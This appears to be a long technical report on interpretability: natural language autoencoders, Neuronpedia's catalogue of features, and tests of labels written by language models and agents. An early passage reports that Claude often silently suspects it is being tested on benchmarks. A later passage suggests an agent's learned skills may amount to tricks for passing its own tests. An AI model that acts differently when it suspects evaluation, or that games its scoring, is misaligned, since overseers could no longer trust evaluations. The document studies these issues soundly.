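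Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that good reconstruction doesn't show that a text describes an activation correctly. The text only has to identify which activation the reconstructor should produce. Similarly, a team could use the name `decrypt_packet` for years without confusion about which function it meant, even though the function computes a checksum.

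Šekrst and Geld apply this to one of Anthropic's main findings, that Claude often suspects a test without mentioning it. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, descriptions indicated this suspicion in 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The share fell when researchers made prompts more realistic and rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the network tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they say this signal could be a response to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting, and it would still rise and fall in the same way.

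Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial answer. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so the reconstructor relies on their ordinary meaning rather than a hidden code. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to verify individual claims. In another experiment, they took the description of an activation at the point where Claude seemed to be planning a rhyme with "rabbit", replaced the rabbit with a mouse, and steered the model with the difference. The new rhyme appeared about half the time. Šekrst and Geld would reply that an edit can push the model towards mice whether or not the original description was accurate. They seem to be right about this, so a description is better treated as a hypothesis to confirm with another method, which is how Anthropic's researchers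 say they use it.

### Whether to keep a catalogue

A verbalizer avoids much of the work that goes into a catalogue because it describes only the activations somebody is studying. Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million features and other directions, most of which nobody will ever need. A verbalizer can also combine ideas freely, while a dictionary has a fixed set of features. The verbalizer may also keep working after small changes to the network. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused autoencoders on lightly retrained versions of their models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

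The verbalizer needs more compute, however. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. After the initial training on summaries, training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Looking up a stored label again takes almost no compute. The calculation behind a sparse autoencoder's feature is also much simpler, so it is less able to add information that was not in the activation.

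The main argument for a catalogue, at least for people who want to share work, is that they can correct it. The verbalizer chooses its words partly at random, so two researchers who ask about the same activation get different descriptions. If one of them proves a claim false, there is no entry to correct, and the next person may read the same claim again. Descriptions also make it harder to compare texts. A researcher can count how often feature 20,511 is active in two sets of conversations, but must search descriptions for words that mean roughly the same thing, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they counted references to Russian and other languages.

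Some researchers now use generated descriptions to fill in a catalogue. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to write a label from a feature's decoder column, without any example texts. Lin and Chanin report that a contributor, Francesco Zaffino, used Gemma's natural language autoencoder to explain sparse autoencoder features, and then used one model's autoencoder to explain another model's features. These labels may include things the verbalizer made up, but each is attached to a feature's index, so everyone sees the same label and can vote on it, test it against the top passages and replace it.

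Researchers could save the descriptions along with the checkpoint, text, token and layer. But each description would concern one moment in one text, so somebody studying a different conversation would have no reason to find it. This matters less if the analysis is easy to repeat, as Basque suggests it now is for agents in hacking contests. In the Russian case, the researchers published their finding about the training data in an ordinary paper, so others can build on it. But anyone who reran the autoencoder on the same conversation would get differently worded descriptions and would have to notice the Russian for themselves.

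## Public annotation on Neuronpedia and released dictionaries

Neuronpedia has kept a public catalogue of the parts of language models since the summer of 2023. According to its posts, pages and data, players of a game wrote many of the early entries.

### Players against GPT-4

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built Neuronpedia using labels and code that OpenAI had just released. The labels were GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in a GPT-2 model, and the code was for writing and scoring them. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported that GPT-4 still explained neurons worse than people did. Lin hoped that people's labels could be used to train a model that explained neurons accurately. He turned the labelling into a role-playing game with pixel art, a leaderboard and an item shop.

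The game compared the score of each player's label with the score of GPT-4's label. A second language model used only the label to predict how active the neuron would be on its top passages, and the label scored higher the closer these predictions were to the real activations. This model often ignored the words around a token, so for a neuron that responded to "cat" only after a colour, "the word cat" could score higher than "cat with a colour before it".

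In a copy of Neuronpedia's comments page from May 2024, one player complains that GPT's incorrect answer scored more points. Another first wrote a slightly better label, but reworded and resubmitted it because the original did not beat GPT-4's.

In his history of the site, Lin counts over 10,000 explanations from players, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. His earlier progress note to donors, in Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, gives about 20,000 explanations and about 10,000 checks of them. He does not explain the difference. Because players could submit several explanations for one neuron, the figure of one half does not show how often people beat GPT-4 per neuron. The scoring also rewards skill at guessing which wording would score well with the scoring model.

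Lin closed the game in early 2024. He wrote that it was "catering to one facet of a specific research question", and that he wanted to serve more researchers. Better neuron labels might have helped somebody train a better explainer, but most neurons are polysemantic, and researchers were turning to features, for which the old labels were useless. There were also far more features than players could label. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who was helping Lin plan the site, had uploaded dictionaries for GPT-2 Small with about 295,000 features, roughly 30 times the number of explanations Lin later counted.

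Lin had wanted to learn from the players' methods as well as their labels. On Manifund, he suggested studying which passages they looked at before finding a good explanation. He reports no such study in his later history.

### From game to public store

Neuronpedia, the site that replaced the game, hosts other people's dictionaries. At its relaunch it had more than 600,000 dashboards, with labels by GPT-3.5-Turbo that the announcement called "not currently amazing". Readers could star, list and comment on features, and could link directly to almost everything. In March 2024 the site added an API, which lets programs fetch the same information.

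Lin and Bloom expected to discard many of the site's functions once researchers had finished with them. In *Announcing Neuronpedia* they wrote that the site would be doing well if it could "continuously make itself obsolete". This suits a young field in which nobody knows which tools will last, but it suits a shared record less well, because readers need to find notes where somebody left them years earlier. OpenAI, by contrast, intended Microscope's pages to be permanent.

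In March 2025 Lin released the site's code and more than four terabytes of data, including over three billion activations and its 50 million explanations. Language models had written nearly all of the site's explanations, which were about 5,000 times as many as the game had collected. Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, offers the code and data under the permissive MIT licence, so anyone can run a copy and load a private dictionary into it. In April 2026 the code repository had 98 forks, or copies made by other developers on GitHub.

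A fork of Neuronpedia does not automatically send data back to the public store. According to the README, a new local copy starts with an empty database, and its owner imports data from that store. Anyone who wants to add dashboards to the store has to contact Lin. If a laboratory corrects labels in its own copy, the public labels stay wrong until the laboratory asks for an upload. Ghidra Server and BinSync have routine ways to merge users' corrections.

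Neuronpedia's supporters include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic. Of the nine featured releases on its front page in 2026, three come from Anthropic and two more from Anthropic's fellows programme. The site lists its funders and anyone can use its tools, but a few laboratories largely determine what outsiders can annotate, because they decide which models and dictionaries to release.

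### What arrives with a dictionary

Four families of dictionaries supply much of the material:

| Family | Developer | Models | What Neuronpedia has added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 | Dashboards and labels, many of them rewritten in November 2025 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Ten versions of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Pages for over 64 million features from sparse autoencoders and transcoders |
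| Llama Scope | OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University | Llama 3.1 8B | Dashboards and labels for dictionaries of different sizes, including 32,768 features at one layer |
| Qwen Scope | Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters | Dashboards and labels for one layer of each model |

A dictionary's developer supplies the weights, but someone else may add the labels later. Google DeepMind had finished the weights of Gemma Scope 2 and published a tutorial for them while Neuronpedia was still uploading dashboards and labels (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). A new dictionary is like a stripped binary whose functions have numbers but no names. Language models then label the whole dictionary at once. The 14 further dictionaries that Lin and Chanin listed in June 2026, including the three from Qwen Scope,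 all had machine-written labels already.

Neuronpedia gives more detail about how some dictionaries were made than others. For a Llama Scope dictionary at layer 21, it lists the number of features, the training texts, the design and the exact point in the network the dictionary reads. For another at layer 9, the page shows only the texts behind the dashboard and the message "No Configuration Found". A researcher who wanted to train a comparable dictionary would have to look elsewhere for the missing details.

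The total number of features on Neuronpedia is now hard to state. The front page lists 40 models and more than five terabytes of data, but its search covers 50 million features and vectors, fewer than the 60 million Lin reported in 2025. The search probably covers only part of the collection. Gemma Scope 2 alone has over 64 million features, so if Neuronpedia has removed nothing since then, it must hold at least 124 million.

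In November 2026 Neuronpedia returned to its original subject, neurons. In its list of posts, it announced 8.6 million neurons for nine models, 1.3 million "Community Explanations", and ICA Lens, a method described in *ICA Lens: Interpreting Language Models Without Training Another Dictionary* (2026). People may not have written all the community explanations, since volunteers also contribute labels that they have generated with language models. If people wrote all 1.3 million, each for a different feature or neuron, their explanations would cover about 1% of the collection.

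### What people have written

The archived comments page is the best direct evidence of what human notes on Neuronpedia look like. It has 53 comments, though it may show only the most recent ones. Roughly nine describe a neuron as a mess or as having several meanings, and about as many are complaints about scores. Others are jokes or apologies for duplicate submissions.

A few comments would be useful to later readers. One reader proposed that a feature responded to titles containing "the" or "of". Another tested this on a sentence about two characters from the game Diablo, Itherael the Archangel of Fate and Deckard Cain the Elder. The feature was active on "the" in both names, though only weakly in the second. The same reader noted that the proposal did not explain weaker activations on Zeus and Obi-Wan. A third suggested that the network might be predicting "the God of Lightning" after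 "Zeus". The comments record a hypothesis, the sentence used to test it, an exception and a possible explanation. None of this would appear in a short label, and most names in a project database have less documentation.

People also refined descriptions in small ways. One wrote that a feature responds to units and words such as "long" and "high", but not to the numbers in a measurement. Another added a cross-reference by hand, linking to a neuron that looked similar.

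Feature pages from the newer dictionaries show less sign of such work. One Llama Scope page has a label written by GPT-4o mini, no comments, and the message "Not in Any Lists". Another Llama Scope page and one from Gemma Scope 2 are in no lists either. Three pages are too few to support an estimate for a collection of this size, but it would be surprising if most features had a human reader.

A user named on a Neuronpedia label may only have requested it from a model. The first neuron in GPT-2 Small has a label from GPT-4 Turbo, "words that indicate personal names or locations". A named user later requested a second label from GPT-5, and that one describes mentions of a particular basketball player and sequences of repeated numerals. The two labels have little in common, and Neuronpedia shows "No Scores" for both. The user's name doesn't show whether they thought the second label was right.

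The game scored players' labels when they submitted them. Cost is probably one reason scores are now missing. In a May 2026 post, Lin and Chanin wrote that labels from the strongest language models can be expensive and that scoring costs even more.

People who group features in attribution graphs might leave more thoughtful notes, because they usually study one prompt in detail. Neuronpedia's posts do not include a count of annotated graphs. In November 2025, the site featured a tool by Giuseppe Birardi that tests a graph's features with extra prompts and automatically groups them into supernodes.

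Lists seem to have been most useful when they accompanied an argument made elsewhere. Bloom used them extensively in a post about his dictionaries, so readers could open the features he was discussing. A later visitor can tell from such a list that someone found the features worth grouping, but the reasons are in the post.

### One explainer for a whole model

A maintainer who changes how a program writes labels can have far more effect than a reader who corrects them one at a time. In April 2026 Neuronpedia published its pages for OpenAI's Python-only model. The existing explainers (the combinations of prompt and software that write labels) had produced "snippets of code" for that model.

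That label is accurate for almost any unit in the model, so it is useless. A reader could not have reported it as an error, and voting among several such labels would not have produced a better one. Lin and colleagues ran the more specific explainer they had written for Python on all the neurons in the model's sublayers that process each token separately, and on the channels that connect its layers. They also had it describe positive and negative activations separately, because both carry meaning in this model. For example, one neuron is strongly positive on the keyword `for` and strongly negative on `sorted`, a function that puts items in order.

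A mistake in the explainer affects every label it produces, as with a tool that copies one analyst's names to similar functions. Lin and colleagues advised researchers to be cautious with the Python pages because the work had not yet been fully validated.

Every explainer involves choices like these. Lin and Chanin call many of the settings "vibes-based", including the wording of the prompt, the evidence shown to the language model and how long the model may think. But Neuronpedia records these choices. Its *np_acts-logits-general* page describes the explainer behind many Gemma labels, names the explainer's author and links to the exact version of its code. Anyone who doubts a label can see how it was produced and rerun the explainer with different evidence.

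This shift shows in the May 2026 post, where Lin and Chanin asked for help with tests of natural language autoencoders, new autoencoders for other models, improvements to training, and a proper study of why the method can label features. They did not ask anyone to label features. They also asked contributors not to paste the requests into an AI agent and send back whatever it produced.

### Finding other people's tools

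Two other researchers, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, are annotating the same Python model on a separate site, Weightpedia. They study individual weights, the numbers that connect one unit to another. They set a weight to zero, measure how much the model's predictions change on many texts, and look at the texts where the weight matters most. They aim to describe the weight precisely enough that the description can be written as a short program that predicts when it matters. This is a stricter test than asking whether a label looks plausible, but someone reading a neuron's page on Neuronpedia would need to know about Weightpedia to find this work.

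Lin and colleagues opened the Interpretability Explorer in April 2026 to deal with this kind of problem. They wrote that, with current AI models, building an interpretability tool often took only a few dollars and a good prompt, but the results were hard to find. People kept asking them which tools were new and whether anyone had replicated a given paper.

Neuronpedia's *Interpretability Explorer*, still marked as beta, is a public map of tools, papers, replications and other resources, grouped by topic. Anyone can submit an item under an existing item, and editors help to fill the map. Lin and colleagues plan to add results from a tool by Zach Goldfine, which has AI agents repeat published experiments on other models and submit what they find for review. People are less likely to publish failed replications than new tools, so a list of failed replications could save researchers as much time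 as a list of new tools.

The Explorer organises research by topic, while labels belong to particular features. If a paper showed that the label on feature 20,511 was wrong, the Explorer could list the paper under sparse autoencoders while the feature's page kept the old label. Wong's reverse-engineering teams had the same problem with their wiki, where a useful page about a function was not attached to the function.

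### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check Neuronpedia's label figures by counting the labels in its public data. A researcher could also use the recorded labelling methods to separate human labels from generated ones and find features on which several models disagree. The site's database also contains comments and lists, but the posts describing the public exports mention only dashboards, labels and similar data, so counting the human notes might require Lin's help.

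The public data would not show how many people read a label or whether it helped them. The closest thing to evidence of use is work that depends on the site. For example, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of public autoencoders, and an interactive version of its results is on Neuronpedia. Lin and Bloom are among its co-authors, so it is not independent evidence that the site is useful to others.

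In his 2024 funding application, Lin proposed publishing two technical notes, each with three case studies of research that Neuronpedia had sped up. The blog's list of posts begins in March 2025 and includes no such note, although some posts feature projects that use the site. Case studies chosen by the site would probably favour its successes. A more informative study would check whether researchers who cited a feature after its label was corrected used the new label or the old one.

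## Tests of feature labels written by language models and agents

A person can test one feature label in a few minutes, as the researcher did with "units of measurement". A whole dictionary has too many features for a person to test this way, so researchers use programs to write, test and revise the labels. The results depend heavily on which texts the test includes.

### Predicting activations from a label

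*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes how EleutherAI's software labels features. The software runs the network on ten million tokens of text and records where each feature is active. For each feature, it shows a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed, and asks for a description. Labels based only on the passages with the strongest activations are concise and specific but often don't cover everything the feature responds to. Sampling evenly from every level of activation makes some labels too broad to be informative.

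William Saunders of OpenAI devised simulation scoring, the method that Neuronpedia's game later used, to grade GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons. The score is the correlation between the activations that a language model predicts from the label, $s_t$, and the real ones, $a_t$, across the tokens of a text:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})(a_t-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2\,\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}}$$

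Perfect predictions score 1 and useless ones about 0. Most of GPT-4's labels scored poorly. OpenAI raised the scores by having GPT-4 suggest counterexamples and then revise each label according to how the neuron responded to them. Annotating agents now work in roughly the same way. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same labels more strictly, by checking whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its label and on no others. Even the labels given the highest confidence had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or none of the effect that the labels implied.

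Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on only a few passages, some with the strongest activations and some chosen at random. This gives the strongest activations too much weight. A feature is typically active on fewer than one passage in 10,000, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* argues that a label should mainly help a reader tell those passages from all the others.

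### A perfect score that depends on the passages

In detection scoring, EleutherAI's classifier test, a language model uses a feature's label to judge whether the feature is active in each passage of a mixed set. In fuzzing, the model reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on the tokens where the feature is active. A label that gives the right word but leaves out the context in which the feature is active can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

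EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. A good test should catch both errors, but whether it does depends on the passages used in the test.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, describe a Neuronpedia label that was too broad. The label for one feature of Qwen3-4B was "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but the feature was inactive when their agent tried sentences with "won't" and "don't". They concluded that the feature detects the ending of "can't".

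Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone tested the original label with detection scoring, using ten of the feature's top passages, all containing "can't". Precision is the share of yes answers that are correct, recall is the share of active passages that get a yes, and F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$.

| The ten passages where the feature is inactive | Yes answers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
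|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages with no contractions | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Passages with "won't", "don't" or "isn't" | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

In the second row, the label does no better than answering yes to everything. Random passages often miss this problem. If 1,000 ordinary passages include five with "can't" and 45 with another contraction, a random sample of ten passages without "can't" has only about a 37% chance of including any of the 45. But someone who used the label to predict activity on all 1,000 passages would say yes to 50 and be right about five.

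Another approach, used by Han and colleagues, is to have a language model write sentences that fit the label, then count how many activate the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest of the feature's top ten passages. If the model wrote ten sentences with ten different contractions, the original label would score 10%. On layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, Neuronpedia's labels averaged 0.52 on simulation scoring, but only 12% of the sentences written from them activated the feature.

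Sentences written from a label will not show that it is too narrow. If the feature were also active on "won't", every sentence written from the label "can't" would still activate it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, therefore add boundary prompts, which are texts close to the label's meaning that should leave the feature inactive. Their input score is

$$S_{in} = \frac{2\cdot \mathrm{Act}\cdot \mathrm{Bnd}}{\mathrm{Act}+\mathrm{Bnd}}$$

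where Act is the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature and Bnd is the share of boundary prompts that do not. The original contraction label, with Act at 0.1 and Bnd at 1, would score 0.18.

The input score still depends on whether the language model includes the right neighbours among the boundary prompts. One of Liu's cases shows how a high score can mislead. For a feature at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia had 45 example passages, in which most of the active tokens were the English word "the". A search of the whole vocabulary found that the feature was also active on "Nel" and "Nella", Italian for "in the". One of the resulting labels, Italian prepositional articles, got perfect Act and Bnd scores. A reader who relied on it would not expect the feature to be active on Neuronpedia's English passages.

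### What activates a feature and what it does

All of these tests concern the input, meaning the texts that activate a feature. An output-side label instead describes what the feature makes the network more likely to write. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* describes a feature near the end of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. The feature is active where such words are likely to come next, which is hard to describe from the preceding text, and its detection score was only 0.6.

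Intervention scoring tests labels of this kind. The software generates text from a set of prompts twice, once normally and once while it alters the feature's activation. A language model then calculates how probable the label is, given each text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\log p(z\mid i) - \mathbb{E}_{g}\log p(z\mid g)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $z$ is the label, $i$ is text generated with the intervention and $g$ is text generated without it. The score is high if the label is much easier to guess from $i$ than from $g$. Researchers have to compare interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention makes the model repeat itself, and repetitive text is easy to describe.

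Liu and colleagues use a measure that takes less computation in their agent, DAFI. The software amplifies the feature in a text where it is already active and lists the tokens whose scores rise or fall most. A language model then marks the tokens that fit the output-side label. The label's score is the sum of the increases for the promoted tokens it covers, minus the decreases for the suppressed tokens it covers, divided by the total increase for all the promoted tokens. Suppose a feature that is active on "cat" raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "fur" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1.5. The label "affectionate words" scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Adjectives" also covers "fierce", so it scores (5 − 1.5)/6, or 0.58. The researchers added the deduction because their original version counted only promoted tokens, and a vague label could cover them all.

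They then compared the two ends of 215 features of Gemma 2 2B for which both labels had passed their tests. In 70.7% of cases, the labels had different meanings:

| Relation | Share | Active on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Shift, a different but related meaning | 63.7% | "tourism" | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
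| Break, no connection found | 7.0% | "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" |

One would expect this of a network that predicts the next word, since its task after "tourism" is to predict what people write next. But the exact percentage depends on what the researchers counted as a shift. They included a feature that is active on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes", although many people would call both the citations and the promoted words legal language. A language model sorted the features, with some review by the researchers, and all the features come from five layers of one small model.

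Even so, a single label will often leave out what a user needs. An input-side label describes where a feature is active, but a user who wants to steer the model needs an output-side label. Neuronpedia has one kind of label that describes only the texts that activate a feature and another that describes both those texts and the promoted tokens in one phrase. A decompiler avoids this problem by printing a function's arguments and return type separately from its name, and a dashboard could similarly put input-side and output-side labels in separate fields.

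### How an agent revises a label

A one-shot label is an untested guess, whereas agents guess and test in a loop. SAGE and FeatureExplainer do this for input-side labels, and DAFI does it for both input-side and output-side labels. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes FeatureExplainer as half of a larger system. The other half searches for features worth explaining.

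1. **Hypothesis.** SAGE writes four competing explanations from the feature's ten top passages. FeatureExplainer can start from somebody else's label. DAFI writes an input-side label, an output-side label and a sentence connecting them.
2. **Probe.** The agent writes test texts and measures the feature's activation on them. FeatureExplainer uses 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not.
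3. **Intervention.** DAFI amplifies the feature at the token where it is most active and looks at the 30 tokens promoted most and the 30 suppressed most. FeatureExplainer can steer the model too, but does not normally use the result to rank labels. SAGE has no such step.
4. **Revision.** SAGE accepts the explanation, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries a different text. FeatureExplainer looks for the weakest of its seven scores and writes new labels to improve them. DAFI changes only the part that failed, reruns the steps that depend on it, and keeps the best version from up to ten rounds.

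DAFI's work on another feature at layer 18 shows why the loop can help. The agent tried each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in the vocabulary alone, and none activated the feature. Someone who stopped there might have recorded the feature as dead. The agent then put the word "Despite" in front of 50,000 randomly chosen tokens, and four of them activated the feature. A full search with "Despite" found 39 such tokens, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". The final input-side label passed both parts of the test.

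FeatureExplainer corrected an early-layer feature's label, which had read "expressions related to knowledge and understanding", especially about technology. The revised labels all mentioned informal French, which the original had missed. For another feature, the agent could not choose between the labels "code with equations" and "technical or scientific writing", so it marked the feature as polysemantic and reported both.

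These agents also keep the evidence that reverse engineers tend to lose. FeatureExplainer logs every hypothesis, test text, activation and score, whereas Participant C's database contained the name `initializeDialog` but no result from the test. The log is useful to other people only if it stays with the label when a catalogue imports it.

### How much the agents improved the labels

Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with SAGE on the input side and with Token Change on the output side. Token Change amplifies a feature, lists the tokens that become more likely, and writes one description without revising it. They also gave the task to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with no limit on token use.

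| Method | Features tested | Input score | Output score | Tokens used per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | not applicable | 0.80 million |
| Token Change | 100 | not applicable | 27.8% | 0.005 million |
| Claude Code | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 13.3 million |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 0.76 million |

The comparison gives DAFI an advantage, because it revises each label until the label passes the same tests that produce the numbers in the table. Token Change does not revise its labels, and SAGE optimises its labels for a somewhat different test. Keeping the best of several rounds can also raise DAFI's score by chance alone. DAFI's gain on the input side is still substantial, and it is based on measurements of whether each text activated the feature.

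DAFI also saves notes on which repairs worked and combines recurring ones into general advice, called skills. The researchers had it interpret 120 features in sequence and regularly tested it on 50 others. The share of these 50 whose three explanations all passed rose from 58% to 92%, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.0 to 2.4. Most of the gain in the pass rate came within the first 20 features. Skills learned on Gemma also raised scores on Qwen3-1.7B, from 41.7% to 49.0% for output and from 75.3% to 80.5% for input.

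The skills are a kind of shared annotation, but they are about the work rather than the network. A label belongs to one feature in one dictionary, while advice such as "try the token in a different context if nothing activates the feature" can be used on any model. Wong's reverse engineers picked up this sort of knowledge by looking over each other's shoulders. But DAFI learned its skills from revisions that raised its own scores, so some may be advice on passing the tests.

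FeatureExplainer's headline win rates do not show that revising a feature's label usually improves it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked each feature's one-shot label against the labels from up to four rounds of revision. A revised label came first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. If all five labels were equally good and ranked at random, a revised label would come first 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini the figure was 64%, so the original label won more often than chance would predict. The French example does show that revision can help a great deal on a particular feature.

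### Scores that do not separate right labels from wrong ones

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's detailed results give some reason for caution about the scores. For the feature that the agent marked as polysemantic, the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" both scored a perfect 1.00 on detection and fuzzing. But the texts for the coding label activated the feature 13 standard deviations more than their controls did, while the gap for the medical label was about one standard deviation, small enough to be chance (p = 0.064).

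One of the revised labels for the French feature also scored 1.00 on detection, but its test texts activated the feature less than the controls did. The paper's appendix defines the positive examples as texts on which the feature is active. That cannot be right here, because active texts would have higher activations than inactive ones. The language model was probably sorting texts that another model had written to fit the label, which it can do perfectly regardless of what activates the feature. A detection score therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers chose the positive examples.

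Even a properly designed score may change when somebody repeats the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, reran the scoring of features from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one choice at a time. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation,

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{between}}{\sigma^2_{between}+\sigma^2_{within}}$$

which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature gets the same score each time, and they treat anything below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. In each cell, the value for Pythia comes before the one for Apertus.

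| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random sample of activating passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| The collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection scores stay fairly consistent when only the wording or the labelling model changes. But a new random sample of passages is enough to change the scores substantially. For both simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Scores may sometimes differ between collections of texts because of a real property of a feature, such as being active only on code, but this does not explain why they also disagreed between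 two general collections of web text.

This does not show in the averages, since mean detection on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections. Researchers often use such averages to compare sparse autoencoder designs, but design never explained more than 11% of the variation in scores, and in that case the choice of texts explained 50%. The paper claims that methods matter more than design, but its comparison is somewhat lopsided because it adds up four sources of variation and compares the total with design alone. The separate figures still support the claim in most cases.

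Labels written under different conditions had similar meanings, according to two automatic measures of similarity, even when their scores differed widely. If those measures are reliable, the labels are more stable than their scores, so a maintainer should not delete a label because of one low score or show only the ten best. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on several random samples and publishing the consistency along with the result. They used one scoring model and one layer of each network, and they tested only whether scores are repeatable. Repeatable scores can still be wrong, for example if a test always gives full marks to wrong labels and lower marks to some correct ones.

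### Language models as judges, and two human raters

A score is less trustworthy the more of it a language model decided. DAFI's input score is the most reliable, because the activations are measured and a model only chooses the test texts. For the output score, software measures which tokens the feature promotes, but a model decides which of them fit the label. The third score, for the sentence that connects the feature's input and output, is a model's judgment on a scale of 1 to 5.

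DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote and judged DAFI's explanations, so Liu and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge the same evidence. The two models made the same pass-or-fail decision on 87.1% of output scores but only 80.4% of judgments of the connecting sentence. Both models could still make the same mistake, such as rating a fluent explanation above a dull one.

Two of the paper's authors also rated 40 of the connecting sentences without seeing the scores or each other's answers. They judged whether each explanation was plausible given the evidence. Their decisions on which sentences were good enough matched the model's on 38 and 37 of the 40, and their ratings correlated with its scores at 0.81 and 0.78. They agreed less on whether a feature's two ends were equivalent, shifted or broken. They chose the same category for 70% of features, and Cohen's kappa was 0.58, where 0 is chance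 agreement and 1 is perfect. The 70.7% figure depends on this same judgement, so it is best read as "most".

Yang's decompiler experiment is a reason not to assume that a better score means a more useful label. Of these studies, DAFI comes closest to a practical test, by using its explanations to pick features for steering. A language model read the explanations for 500 features that AxBench had matched to concepts, and judged which would steer Gemma 2 2B well. The chosen features scored 23.2% better than the unfiltered set on a measure that combines steering quality with the number of features kept. The paper also reports a gain of 30.5% over a rival filter, but that filter did worse than no filter. GPT-4o mini judged the steered text.

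## Choosing what to annotate among millions of features

The agent DAFI revises each label until it passes a set of tests. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, it used about 758,000 tokens per feature, far more than one-shot labeling uses. At that rate, labeling a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 12.4 billion tokens, and a million features about 758 billion.

| Method | Tokens per feature | 16,384 features | One million features |
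|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot label from 40 passages of 32 tokens | at least 1,280 | at least 21 million | at least 1.3 billion |
| Token Change, also one-shot | 4,840 | 79 million | 4.8 billion |
| DAFI | 758,000 | 12.4 billion | 758 billion |
| Claude Code with no token limit | 13.3 million | 218 billion | 13.3 trillion |

The first row counts only the passages, not the instructions or the answer. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* prices labels of this kind at $200 per million features, which works out at no more than 16 cents per million tokens. At 16 cents per million tokens, DAFI would cost about $120,000 for a million features. DAFI ran on a different model, so the real figure could be well above or below this. DAFI used only 14.5% fewer tokens when Liu and colleagues gave it advice it had learned on another model.

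One-shot labels are therefore cheap enough to produce for every feature in a large public collection. Repeated testing costs hundreds of times more, so someone has to choose which features to test that way.

### Five ways to rank features

Activation density, the share of tokens on which a feature is active, is the easiest ranking to use because dashboards already show it. Skipping the rarest features saves time, but some may look rare only because the sample lacks the texts that activate them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* reports results from running ten million tokens through dictionaries of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of the features at each layer were never active and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With texts closer to the dictionaries' training data, these shares fell to 1% and 15%. A feature for an unusual but dangerous request could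 easily rank near the bottom.

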